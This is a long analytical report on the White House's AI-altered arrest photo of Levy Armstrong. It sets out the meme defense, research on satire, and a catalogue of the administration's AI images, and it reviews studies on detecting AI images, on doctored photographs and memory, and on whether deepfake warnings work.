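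Nobody polled those viewers. The best evidence that people saw through the picture is the many comments from X users who suspected an edit, but commenters are a small and unusually alert part of an audience, and some of them had seen Noem's version. The columnist's worry is a reasonable guess about everyone else. At least, officials had no basis for assuming everyone would get the joke.

A false belief about the tears could also matter in court. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defense attorney, told The Intercept that the picture makes Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared, and some people may interpret that as guilt." Her lawyer, Kushner, told CBS News that the White House was prejudicing potential jurors. Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, was less troubled. He said he would work to prevent a repeat but didn't expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose a serious penalty over the picture.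 He thought the real outrage was that the government had turned "a simple disorderly conduct case" into a federal prosecution. Kuby may well be right that the prosecution is the greater wrong, but that doesn't support the idea that the picture was harmless because it was a meme.

### Zach Henry's account

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who founded the influencer marketing firm Total Virality, gave the fullest explanation of how the picture was supposed to work. He generally praised the White House's social media team. He told Huamani that people who are "terminally online" see such a picture and "instantly recognize it as a meme." Their grandparents may not understand it, "but because it looks real," they ask their children or grandchildren about it. He said a fierce reaction is also useful because it helps the picture spread.

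This matches what White House staff had said about their work. In *Memer-in-Chief*, an interview for the conservative Daily Signal, Dorr told Devlin (2025) that the team was "arming people with the tools to go start conversations in their communities." In Maher's *‘Clever and a little bit offensive’*, an unnamed White House official made a more democratic-sounding case to CNN, saying that government accounts had been "sterile" for too long and that the administration wanted to speak to Americans the way they speak to one another. The same story reports that the staff once carried a poster mocking people who were shocked by their posts to the television cameras on the White House lawn. The account then published a photograph of it with the comment that nothing in the Constitution forbids "banger memes."

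Independent researchers agree with Henry about how attention works. Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, told NPR that "attention is the currency" and that an angry comment is worth as much as a friendly one. In a Social Science Space summary of their study, researchers who work on public information campaigns advised campaigners to consider humor because it can extend a campaign's reach through sharing and conversation. The argument is weaker on how long the attention lasts. Someone familiar with the digital operation in Trump's first term told CNN that the current approach wins quick engagement but "the moment dies fast."

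Henry convincingly explains why a communications team would post such a picture, but as a defense of the picture, his explanation is weak. In his telling, the grandparents ask about the picture because it looks real. They would have much less to ask about if they could see at once that it was a joke. Henry is therefore conceding the main point, that some viewers will at first take the picture for a record of what happened, or at least be unable to tell, and he treats their confusion as part of how the post succeeds.

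He could make the weaker claim that the confusion is brief because the family conversation clears it up, but that depends on the grandparents asking and the grandchildren knowing about the edit. A grandchild could recognize the White House's style without knowing that Levy Armstrong stayed calm, and so explain the joke but leave the grandparents believing she cried. Other viewers will scroll on without asking anyone. If one view in a hundred ended with someone believing in the tears and never asking, that would make 25,000 such views by the first afternoon, though one person can account for several views.

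One effect of the outrage favors Henry's side. People who were angry about the picture also shared the comparison with Noem's photograph, so the quarrel spread the correction as well as the fake to a larger audience. A fake that drew less attention might have fooled a larger share of the people who saw it. But the correction came from the critics, and the White House added only Jackson's joke about them.

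### What happens when people think something is a joke

The meme defense assumes that the picture has no further influence on a viewer who recognizes it as a joke. Experiments on political comedy give some reason to doubt this.

In 2007 the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published two studies of how people respond to funny messages on serious subjects. They were interested in *discounting*, which means deciding that a message is only a joke and setting it aside when forming an opinion. In the first study, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found a monologue funnier generally liked the speaker more, followed the text more closely and argued against it less in their heads, but they also discounted it more.

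The second study tested this more directly. Each of 204 new students read one of four versions of a message drawn from Chris Rock's comedy. Some versions were funnier than others, and the researchers told only some students that the words were a comedian's. Again, students read the funny versions as carefully as the serious ones but discounted them more, and the humor made the message no more persuasive at first. A week later, the comic version had gained influence. Psychologists call this delayed gain a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember what a message said for longer than they remember their reason for dismissing it.

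This suggests that someone who knew on Thursday that the arrest picture had been edited might later remember a sobbing woman in handcuffs and forget about the edit. That is a guess, and the studies support it only loosely, because the students read transcripts and gave opinions on public issues, whereas the question here is whether people misremember an event after seeing a photograph. The result is stronger evidence against the general idea that a joke has no lasting effect once the audience has understood it.

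People who don't realize that a message is a joke can't discount it as one. Research on satire shows that people miss jokes even when the humor is much easier to spot than it was here. In a study published in 2009 by Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam, 332 people watched a clip from *The Colbert Report*, a comedy show whose host played a pompous conservative commentator. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to see satire. People tend to interpret an ambiguous joke in the way that suits them, so the administration's supporters and critics could read the White House's picture differently.

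There has been less research on jokes by public bodies, and it deals with far milder material. In *When government science organizations violate expectations*, Essary, Lu and Cushing examined how humorous posts about climate change, wildfires and encounters with wild animals affect an agency's perceived expertise, trustworthiness and likability. They reasoned that people expect government agencies to be formal, so a joke may surprise them. The posts were good-natured and didn't make fun of any group of people, so the results can't be applied to a post that ridicules someone the government is prosecuting.

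The closest evidence on people mistaking jokes for news comes from repeated surveys that Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen ran in 2019. In each, they asked more than 800 Americans whether they believed claims from popular but false political stories, some of which came from satirical websites. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 false claims that began on the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. Democrats more often believed claims from The Onion, and nearly one in eight was certain that a Trump adviser had questioned the value of the rule of law. Both sites openly publish only satire. The White House account, by contrast, mixes jokes with genuine announcements of arrests and policies, so even a reader who knows the picture came from that account can't tell whether it is a joke or an announcement.

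## Which kinds of altered and generated images the White House posts

Henry's claim that people who spend much of their time online would instantly recognize the arrest photo as a meme depends on what they were used to seeing from the White House. By January 2026, it had posted images of the president as a king, a Jedi and the pope, and of a Democratic senator dressed as Eva Perón. Most of these images were too absurd to be mistaken for real photos.

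### The official account and Trump's own

News stories often say that "the White House" posted something when it came from Trump's personal account on Truth Social, the social network his company runs. The arrest photo came from the official White House account on X. That account also posts real announcements, so followers have more reason to expect accuracy from it than from the president's late-night posts.

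Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted the posts that used AI on Trump's and the White House's accounts after his second inauguration. By late October 2025, Trump's account had 36 and the White House's had at least 14. Of the 36 on Trump's account, 21 promoted him or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three made points about policy.

Trump's account became busier in 2026, averaging about 20 posts a day, many of them with AI imagery, according to *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026), an AFP story carried by Citizen Digital. That average includes posts without AI, so it can't be compared directly with the 36. The same story says it is unclear how much of the feed Trump posts himself and how much his staff posts.

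The two accounts also influence each other. In February 2025 Trump likened himself to a king on Truth Social, and less than an hour later the White House posted an AI-generated picture of him as a king on X. His own account posted the picture of him as pope and the White House reposted it, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*. So the president's taste shapes the official account, though its staff could decline to follow him.

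### Looking real and being possible

Viewers are likely to believe that a picture records a real event if it looks like a photograph and shows something that could have happened. Many of the administration's pictures meet only one of these conditions. The image of Trump as pope looked like a photograph, but everyone knew he wasn't the pope. The cartoon of the weeping detainee was obviously a drawing, though it showed a real event. The table lists the best-documented cases, roughly from hardest to easiest to mistake for a real photograph.

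| Date | Account | What it showed | Looks photographic? | Could have happened? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Trump | The Obamas' faces on apes | No | No | Defended, then deleted and blamed on a staffer |
| March 2025 | White House | Cartoon of a weeping detainee | No | Yes, she had wept | "The memes will continue" |
| May 2025 | Both | Trump as pope | Yes | No | "They can't take a joke?" |
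| October 2025 | Trump | Trump dropping feces on protesters from a jet | Yes | No | House Speaker Mike Johnson called it satire |
| September 2025 | Trump, then White House | Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero | Yes | Hardly | Vance promised to stop if the shutdown ended |
| July 2026 | Trump | The Obamas boarding a graffiti-covered Air Force One | Yes | Hardly | No immediate reply |
| September 2025 | Trump | Fake Fox News segment on a miracle bed | Yes | Yes, as a broadcast | "He likes to share memes" |
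| September 2026 | Trump | Xi Jinping's arrival, with people changed or missing | Yes | Yes | No comment |
| January 2026 | White House | Levy Armstrong in tears | Yes | Yes | "The memes will continue" |

The news reports on these posts don't mention a label on any of them, though adding one would have been easy. In September 2026 Trump shared an advertisement for Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, that used an AI clone of his voice. A small line at the bottom read, "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission," according to The Daily Beast. The White House posted Levy Armstrong's altered arrest photo without a disclosure or her permission.

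### Cartoons and fantasy portraits

The detainee in the cartoon was Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, whom ICE officers had arrested in Philadelphia in March 2025. The White House had already posted about her before it posted the cartoon on 27 March, drawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. That week, users were turning photographs into Ghibli-style pictures with ChatGPT's new image tool. A journalist's article reposted on providence.root.sx describes a real photograph of her handcuffed and weeping in a parking lot.

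Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, recorded more than 51 million views of the cartoon within a day. The arrest photo, altered to give Levy Armstrong realistic tears, had about 2.5 million views by the afternoon it was posted. The first figure covers more hours, which partly explains the gap, but the cartoon shows that a White House picture didn't need to look real to reach a huge audience.

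The fantasy portraits are mostly of Trump. He posted the one of himself as pope less than two weeks after Pope Francis died. When a reporter told him that some Catholics were offended, he replied, "They can't take a joke?" He also said that he had nothing to do with making it and that "somebody did it in fun," as Tuquero reports. Trump shrugged off the reporter's next question, about the use of the official account. The joke defense is strongest here because nobody came away with a false belief about who was pope, even if one finds the picture disrespectful.

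In April 2026, Trump posted an image of himself as Jesus, which upset some of his supporters. He later said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. Boak (2026) notes in *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* that the figure wore Biblical robes and had light coming from his hands.

### Mockery of opponents

The pictures of opponents are harder to sort, because an absurd image can carry a claim that people are meant to believe. The clearest example is a video Trump posted on 29 September 2025, as a government shutdown approached. It put a sombrero and handlebar mustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and made Senator Chuck Schumer appear to say that nobody liked Democrats. The costume was obviously fake, but the video supported the Republican talking point that Democrats were shutting down the government to get free healthcare for immigrants without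 legal status. PolitiFact had found that claim false, which viewers could not have learned by checking whether the footage was real. Users reshared the video 19,400 times, more than any other AI post on Trump's account up to then.

The White House played the video on a loop in its briefing room. Vance promised that the "sombrero memes will stop" once Democrats agreed to end the shutdown. The White House posted another sombrero image the next year. On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, its account shared a picture of a pumpkin with a sombrero carved into it and the words "Spooky szn is here," according to ABC News' *Trump administration's social media posts ahead of elections criticized for being inflammatory* (2026). That story, from the Associated Press, calls the picture a photo, while Comic Sands' *White House Ripped After Posting Halloween Photo Of Racist Stereotype*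 (2026) calls it AI-generated. The difference matters little, because a real pumpkin could easily be carved this way, and critics objected to the ethnic stereotype, which would be the same in a real photograph.

The most widely condemned post was a video of the Obamas that Trump's account shared in early February 2026. The minute-long clip presented conspiracy theories about the 2020 election and ended with the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. *Trump posts racist meme of the Obamas* (Shivaram, 2026) reports that press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the clip at first. Then the post disappeared, and the White House said that a staffer had posted it "erroneously." When a reporter asked Trump that evening whether he would apologize, he refused, saying, "I didn't make a mistake" (Michigan Public, *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas*,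 2026). His answer is compatible with a staffer having made the mistake, but either explanation is hard to reconcile with Leavitt's original defense, because if the clip was acceptable, posting it wasn't an error.

Five months later he posted a falsified picture of the couple waving from the stairs of an Air Force One covered in graffiti. This one looked more like an ordinary news photograph. CP24's *Trump posts a doctored photo of the Obamas and Air Force One* (2026) describes them smiling at the top of the stairs, as presidents and their wives do in many real pictures. Only the graffiti is out of place, and viewers will get the joke if they know that the Air Force would never let the plane fly like that. The White House didn't immediately respond to questions about the picture, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump shares fake picture of Barack, Michelle Obama* (2026).

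### Two people under arrest

Two later posts about people whom federal agents had arrested make the best comparison with the picture of Levy Armstrong.

Don Lemon, the journalist who had followed the protesters into Cities Church, was arrested in his Los Angeles hotel around midnight on the night of 29 January 2026. At 9:50 the next morning, the White House account posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons…" and emojis. He was still in custody and didn't appear before a judge until 2 p.m., according to *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*. His lawyers say the White House used the post to celebrate its "humiliation ritual," meaning the midnight arrest and the hours in custody. They don't say that anyone altered the picture, which they surely would have if they had thought so.

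The post came eight days after the arrest photo, from the same account and about the same protest. It was a cruel joke about a man in custody, but it contained no false details, and the pun on his name made the mockery clear. If the White House wanted to mock Levy Armstrong's arrest, it could have done so the same way with Noem's photograph.

The other post came from Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, on 31 October 2026. It showed a Black man burning what looked like a banknote in front of stacks of cash, inside fake packaging for a Halloween costume called "SNAP fraudster," a reference to the federal food assistance program. ABC News traced the photograph to an Instagram account called Shawty Dred. Earlier that month, federal agents had arrested Mercedes Reshard New, whom prosecutors identify as Shawty Dred, and accused him of fraudulently obtaining more than $4 million in food benefits.

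Here the fake part is obvious, and the image of the man appears to be real. The text is a bigger problem because it says "this one comes with a prison sentence," although he had only been charged. Rollins treated an accusation as a conviction, as the White House did in its post about "church riots."

### Realistic edits

Apart from the arrest photo, the most thoroughly described edit of a real photograph is a picture of Chinese President Xi Jinping's arrival at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, on 23 September 2026. Trump posted it on Truth Social the next day. The original, by a photographer for the agency Getty Images, shows Monica Crowley, the 58-year-old chief of protocol, with her hair blowing across her face. Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, an article in the celebrity magazine OK!, lists the differences:

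- A younger blonde woman with perfectly still hair stands where Crowley stood.
- The first ladies, Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan, are gone.
- Trump, who winced in the original as a military plane flew over, looks untroubled.
- He has lost the glove from his left hand.
- The words "Only Trump" and some stars float above the two leaders.

Some observers thought the new face resembled Natalie Harp, Trump's 35-year-old assistant. The Daily Beast's *White House Addresses Viral AI Image of Trump and Natalie Harp* covers a fake romantic picture that also includes her. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* identified the woman as Harp and didn't mention Crowley. It also said the first ladies might have been cropped out or hidden rather than erased.

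The replacement of one woman with another may have been an accident of AI editing. An AI editor asked to improve Trump's expression would redraw the whole picture, and it would have to guess at details such as a small face half covered by hair. The missing glove fits this explanation, since nobody had an obvious reason to remove it. Neither Trump nor the White House commented, so it remains unclear whether the swap was deliberate.

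The slogan and stars made the picture look like a poster but didn't indicate that the people in it had been changed, just as the large "ARRESTED" on the arrest photo didn't indicate that it had been altered. The Xi picture could do much less harm than the arrest photo. It flattered the president and was probably just embarrassing to Crowley, who was not facing a criminal trial. Three weeks later Trump posted another seemingly harmless edit, an apparently AI-altered picture of a restored White House column, described in gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026).

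The fake Fox News segment also belongs in this group, although it was a fabricated broadcast rather than an edited news photograph. In September 2025 Trump's account shared the clip, in which he appeared to promote "medbeds," imaginary beds said to cure diseases. Believers in this conspiracy theory could easily have taken it for a real announcement. The account later deleted it. Asked what Trump had meant to communicate, Leavitt answered that "he likes to share memes." A White House official had therefore described a realistic fake as a meme almost four months before the arrest photo.

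### The memes before the midterms

Trump and the White House posted an unusually large number of memes over Labor Day weekend in 2026, Boak reported for the Associated Press. In one video, Trump used the ring of the comic-book hero Green Lantern to build a border wall and a row of factories. Another post showed him in a U.S. hockey uniform, towering over Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who cowered on the ice. In a third, he stood on a warship as it bombarded an enemy fleet. Staff had also made simple video games, including a copy of Tetris called "Build the Wall."

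The White House press office didn't respond to Boak's request for comment. The nearest thing to an official defense in the story is a recent post by Dorr that reads, "The memes will continue. The winning will continue." Only his separate reply of 22 January answered questions about Levy Armstrong's picture, and Rand was also criticizing that reply. By September, Dorr had used the line for images as different as a cartoon, a doctored arrest photo and a batch of superhero fantasies.

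Boak contrasted the images of an all-powerful president with gasoline at $4.15 a gallon, an unpopular war with Iran and an approval rating of 33%. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, said the posts can energize Trump's base but that undecided voters "are not going to be won over with memes." The share of adults who strongly approved of Trump had fallen from 22% early in his term to 15%, but prices were rising and the war was going badly, so the polling doesn't show whether the memes slowed the decline or added to it.

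Officials defended the pictures less often as time went on. In 2025 they usually responded to criticism, most often by saying that critics couldn't take a joke. From June 2026 onward, reporters mostly got no reply. The staff may have decided that the argument was no longer worth having, or they may have been busier before an election. Deletions were rare throughout. The posts that disappeared (the medbed clip, the ape video and the Jesus image) were all on Trump's own account, and the last two had offended people in his own party or among his supporters. The arrest photo, which mainly offended his opponents, was not deleted.

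### Was the arrest photo a break with earlier practice?

It was a small step in subject and a large one in kind.

In the ten months before the altered arrest photo, the White House had posted at least three other images of its targets crying. After the cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez, it posted an AI-altered photograph of Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, in tears in July 2025, which the progressive news site Common Dreams recalled in its story on the arrest photo. In September 2025 it posted an image of Senator Elizabeth Warren weeping in costume as Eva Perón, the Argentine first lady, after Warren criticized Trump's support for Argentina's president. The official reply about the arrest photo also had a precedent, since in March 2025 the White House had answered a reporter by pointing to Dorr's post about memes.

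The Gomez picture matters most here because the White House had already added tears to a photograph of a real person, so claims that January was the first time are too strong. But Gomez is a member of Congress who can answer an insult the same day before a large audience, and he was not facing a jury trial that could send him to prison. Levy Armstrong was in custody, and the White House presented the picture as showing how she had behaved a few hours earlier.

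The altered arrest photo is the only documented post on the official account that started from a news photograph taken that day, falsified how an arrested person had reacted, and left no visible sign of the change. The cartoon also showed an arrest and tears, but it was a drawing. The post about Lemon's arrest mocked him but used a photograph that no one has alleged was altered. *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals* (2025), an AFP story carried by The Standard in November 2025, had already described this as the first administration to make "hyper-realistic fake visuals" a core communications strategy. That description fits the texture of the images, but the story's opening examples show Trump as a king, a fighter pilot and Superman, which nobody could mistake for news.

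The record doesn't quite support the conclusion that realistic edits are rare on the White House account, because a list built from news coverage will be less complete for convincing fakes than for crude ones. Anyone can tell that an image of the president dressed as Superman is fake, but people notice a subtle edit only if they have the original to compare, as they did with Noem's post and the Getty photograph of Xi's arrival.

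### Opponents and campaigns

The administration's opponents have shared fakes too. Huamani described the arrest photo as part of a "deluge" of AI-edited imagery from across the political spectrum after the Minneapolis shootings. Besides the clips of women driving away from ICE officers, fabricated videos showed people shouting at officers or throwing food in their faces. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, thought most of the videos came from accounts that wanted clicks. But he said people who oppose ICE were among those watching, perhaps as "fan fiction" or in the hope that the resistance was real.

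At least one elected Democrat used an altered picture of the shootings. A few days after Alex Pretti's death, Dick Durbin of Illinois displayed a still of the killing in a speech on the Senate floor. Someone had sharpened the image with AI, and one of the agents in it had no head. A senator showing an AI-edited picture of a killing as evidence can mislead people at least as badly as the White House posting a fake picture of someone crying. But unlike the White House, Durbin's office said it regretted the mistake once people pointed it out, and that staff hadn't realized the picture had been edited.

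Much of what opponents make is parody. When the White House shared a poster of Trump in the style of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in July 2026, critics quickly made versions that showed him apparently asleep or added the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein to the collage. Gilmour (2026) collected several in *White House’s Taylor Swift-Inspired Meme Celebrating Trump Ignites Merciless Remix Pile-On*. Joe Biden's White House had also used memes, embracing a joke version of him with lasers for eyes, which Boak describes as an answer to doubts about his age.

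AI use in campaign advertising is much more lopsided. Alice Marwick argued in The Bulwark that generative AI lets the right bring "its inflammatory rhetoric to life," and Raw Story's *'Right-wing fantasy'* (2026) concluded from her article that conservatives have embraced such imagery in a way the left hasn't. Its examples include deepfakes of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, singing show tunes in support of transgender rights. Both outlets are hostile to Trump, but spending figures also show this imbalance. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, attributed about 90% of the midterm ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore at most about $62,000.

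Those sums cover many harmless uses, such as generating a street or a factory instead of paying for stock footage. But some campaigns showed opponents saying invented words, as in a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

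## What altered images do to belief and trust

The researchers who criticized the arrest photo in January 2026 made several claims about how such pictures affect viewers. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told Huamani that most viewers can't tell when a video is fake. Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, said that an altered image from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening, instead of showing what is actually happening," and that such posts erode trust in the government. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, thought they also give other powerful people permission to post fakes. Experiments offer evidence on most of these claims, and they support the claims about belief better than those about trust.

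### Can people spot AI images?

People often do little better than guessing when they try to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Guessing gets half the answers right in a test with equal numbers of each. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures 20 at a time and were right 54% of the time, taking about seven seconds per picture. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result doesn't show how well people do with an average picture in their feeds.

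People did better in a much larger test summarized in *What you see is not what you get anymore*. In that test, 50,444 people made nearly 750,000 judgments of portraits, full-figure shots and group scenes, and were right about three quarters of the time. The same summary describes a study in which 3,002 people in several countries scored slightly below half on images. The tests used different pictures from different generators, which probably explains much of the gap.

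*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people distinguished AI images from real photographs with 69% accuracy for everyday scenes and 60% for more specialized ones. They recognized about 80% of the real photographs in both categories, so most of their errors were AI images that they accepted as real.

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the case of the arrest photo. They gave ChatGPT a real photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose, with everything else unchanged. When 115 people tried to tell the generated pictures from the real photographs in a mixed set, they were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Knowing a celebrity's face well helped people recognize the real photographs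 but didn't help them spot the fakes.

In the next experiment, 127 other people saw each picture between two photographs labeled as real. They caught far more of the fakes, though they still missed almost half. Another 120 people looked at three unlabeled pictures at a time and had to find the fake, if there was one. They picked it out 33% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Comparison seems to help most when viewers know which pictures are real.

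| Test | Right overall | AI images caught | Real photos recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 50,444 people, in *What you see is not what you get anymore* | About 75% | 76% | 74% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday scenes | 69% | 58% | 80% |
| The same, specialized scenes | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented faces | 43% | 20% | 62% |
| The same, celebrities | 52% | 32% | 70% |
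| The same, celebrities beside labeled real photos | 58% | 56% | 62% |

(The last two columns for Kramer and colleagues are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't average exactly to the overall score.)

The fakes in these tests were all generated entirely by AI, so people could look for a malformed hand or strange lettering anywhere in the frame. In the White House's arrest photo, almost all the clues were in the face, which should make the edit harder to spot. The participants also knew that some pictures were fake, while people scrolling through X had no such warning. But people on X could read the replies or compare the picture with the one Noem had posted.

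Practice helps people spot AI images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people caught 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing some examples. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which American intelligence analysts got better at telling AI images from real ones after an expert gave them a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI images and seven real ones. Few people who saw the arrest photo will have had such a lesson, and many who need one may not realize it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people could not tell real videos from deepfakes (AI fakes that show people saying or doing things they never did) but overestimated their ability to.

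### Doctored photographs and memory

The best-known evidence that a false picture can have a lasting effect comes from *Changing History* (Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus, 2007), published long before AI image editors. The researchers showed Italians photographs of the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. Some people saw the originals. Others saw a Beijing picture with large crowds added beside the line of tanks, or a Rome picture with extra police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators.

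The participants then answered questions from memory. Of the students who saw the real Rome photograph, 34% said people had been hurt at the march, compared with 67% of those who saw the doctored one, according to the teaching summary *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*. Those who saw the doctored photograph also remembered the march as more violent. In a second experiment, with 112 people aged 50 to 84, the doctored picture made participants less willing to join a similar demonstration.

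*Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), a press statement from UC Irvine, Elizabeth Loftus's university, reported that viewers remembered the events as bigger and more violent. More exactly, they remembered the Beijing event as bigger and the Rome event as more violent, each matching what the researchers had added to the picture.

Most of the 187 students in the first experiment were women studying psychology, but the older group showed similar effects. A more important limitation is that the researchers didn't reveal the doctoring until the end. The experiment shows how a fake affects people who think it is real, whereas reporters exposed the White House's picture within hours.

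Nash (2018), in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, tested fakes that people had good reason to disbelieve. In his first experiment, 203 British adults looked at a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. One group saw the original, another saw a version with protest placards and riot police added, and a third saw that altered version with a prominent note in the corner reading "This image has been Photoshopped." After the picture was removed from view, all participants estimated how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest.

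The median answer was 5 for the original, 35 for the fake and 10 for the fake with the note. The note may have helped, but the median was still higher than for the original, and the difference between the two fake groups was too uncertain for Nash to rely on. Some participants could have missed the note or assumed that only the colors had been touched up. In a small pilot, 27 of 32 people could repeat the gist of the note.

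To deal with that problem, Nash ran two more experiments, with 174 and 212 people, using a photograph from the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. This time the sign of a fake was poor editing instead of a note. He used the original, a skillful fake with anti-monarchy protesters, and a crude one with mistakes such as a police motorcycle missing its front wheel. Even the crude fake raised people's estimates of how many protesters had been there.

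Nash combined the three experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The convincing fakes raised estimates of protesters by 0.7 standard deviations and the obvious ones by 0.5, which are fairly large effects for a single glance at a picture. The effect was strongest on what the pictures showed, protesters, and weaker on what people had to infer, such as arrests. Most other beliefs barely changed, and neither kind of fake reliably changed how people felt about the wedding or whether they would protest at such an event.

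If the arrest photo works the same way, it will mainly leave people believing that Levy Armstrong sobbed, and will affect opinions about her guilt less, if at all. Nash's graphic artist made a similar edit, changing the torchbearer's face from jubilant to worried. But Nash didn't ask about the torchbearer's mood, so the experiment can't show whether a false expression stays in people's memories.

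Nash suggests two ways an obvious fake could change people's minds, though he tested neither directly. Seeing protesters in a picture makes it easier to think of protest at that event, and people may mistake this ease for memory. The picture may also remind people of images of real protests elsewhere, which they then associate with the wrong event. The delayed forgetting found in the comedy experiments is an unlikely explanation here because the participants answered within minutes.

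Political loyalty may add to the effect. Nash describes a 2013 study by Frenda and colleagues that used doctored photographs of political events that never happened, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's former president. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the events, and they were especially likely to remember those that suited their own politics. If the same pattern holds for the arrest photo, people whose politics it suits would be the most likely to remember the false tears as real.

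### When viewers know the video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, used much blunter warnings than a note in the corner of a picture, which is easy to overlook. Their first two experiments involved 450 Americans, most of whom watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, 223 British people watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. For each story, the researchers made a real video with an actor and a deepfake with the same script.

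Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake." In the second experiment only, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. For the second and third experiments, the table shows the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
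| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

A control group in the second experiment saw the bribe video with slot-machine noise covering the confession, and 10.4% of them judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. Compared with that baseline, a specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Across all three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who saw a deepfake after a specific warning still based a guilty verdict on it. The word "most" in the paper's abstract is accurate for this total, but the majority is only 53%.

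Some of those people didn't believe the warning, but many did. Between 45% and 54% of participants who read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt, depending on the experiment.

The study's design may partly explain this seemingly irrational result. Carter, the scandal and the fake video were all made up, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as moviegoers accept that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion. The groups were also small, with only 34 to 40 people in each group that saw a clear version of the bribe video in the second experiment.

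*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic finding on a larger scale. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness naming a local politician as the driver, and the rest saw no video. Viewers who were warned that the video was probably a deepfake were less sure of the politician's guilt than unwarned viewers, but still more sure than people who had seen no video. Combining the warning with a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor.

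The story was again fictional, but Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to real corrections too. When people learn that part of an account is false, they are left with a gap (in the story, who drove the car), and they may keep using the false part because they have nothing to replace it with. In Levy Armstrong's case, Noem's photograph and the husband's video can fill that gap for people who see them, because they show what Levy Armstrong's face really looked like. Someone who only reads that the picture "was altered" has no true image to replace the false one and may not know that the tears were the false part.

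The guilt results are a poor guide to the criminal case, since a genuine confession is strong evidence and crying during an arrest is evidence of almost nothing. Still, jurors might not find it easy to put the picture out of their minds. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, on what happens when judges tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. They give it as one reason to expect discredited information to keep influencing people.

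An experiment on politicians' reputations may be more relevant to the arrest photo. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries in which participants mostly recognized deepfakes of politicians saying bizarre things, but the politicians' reputations suffered anyway. An image can humiliate someone even when viewers know it is false, and those who knew Levy Armstrong's tears were false still saw a convincing image of her sobbing in handcuffs.

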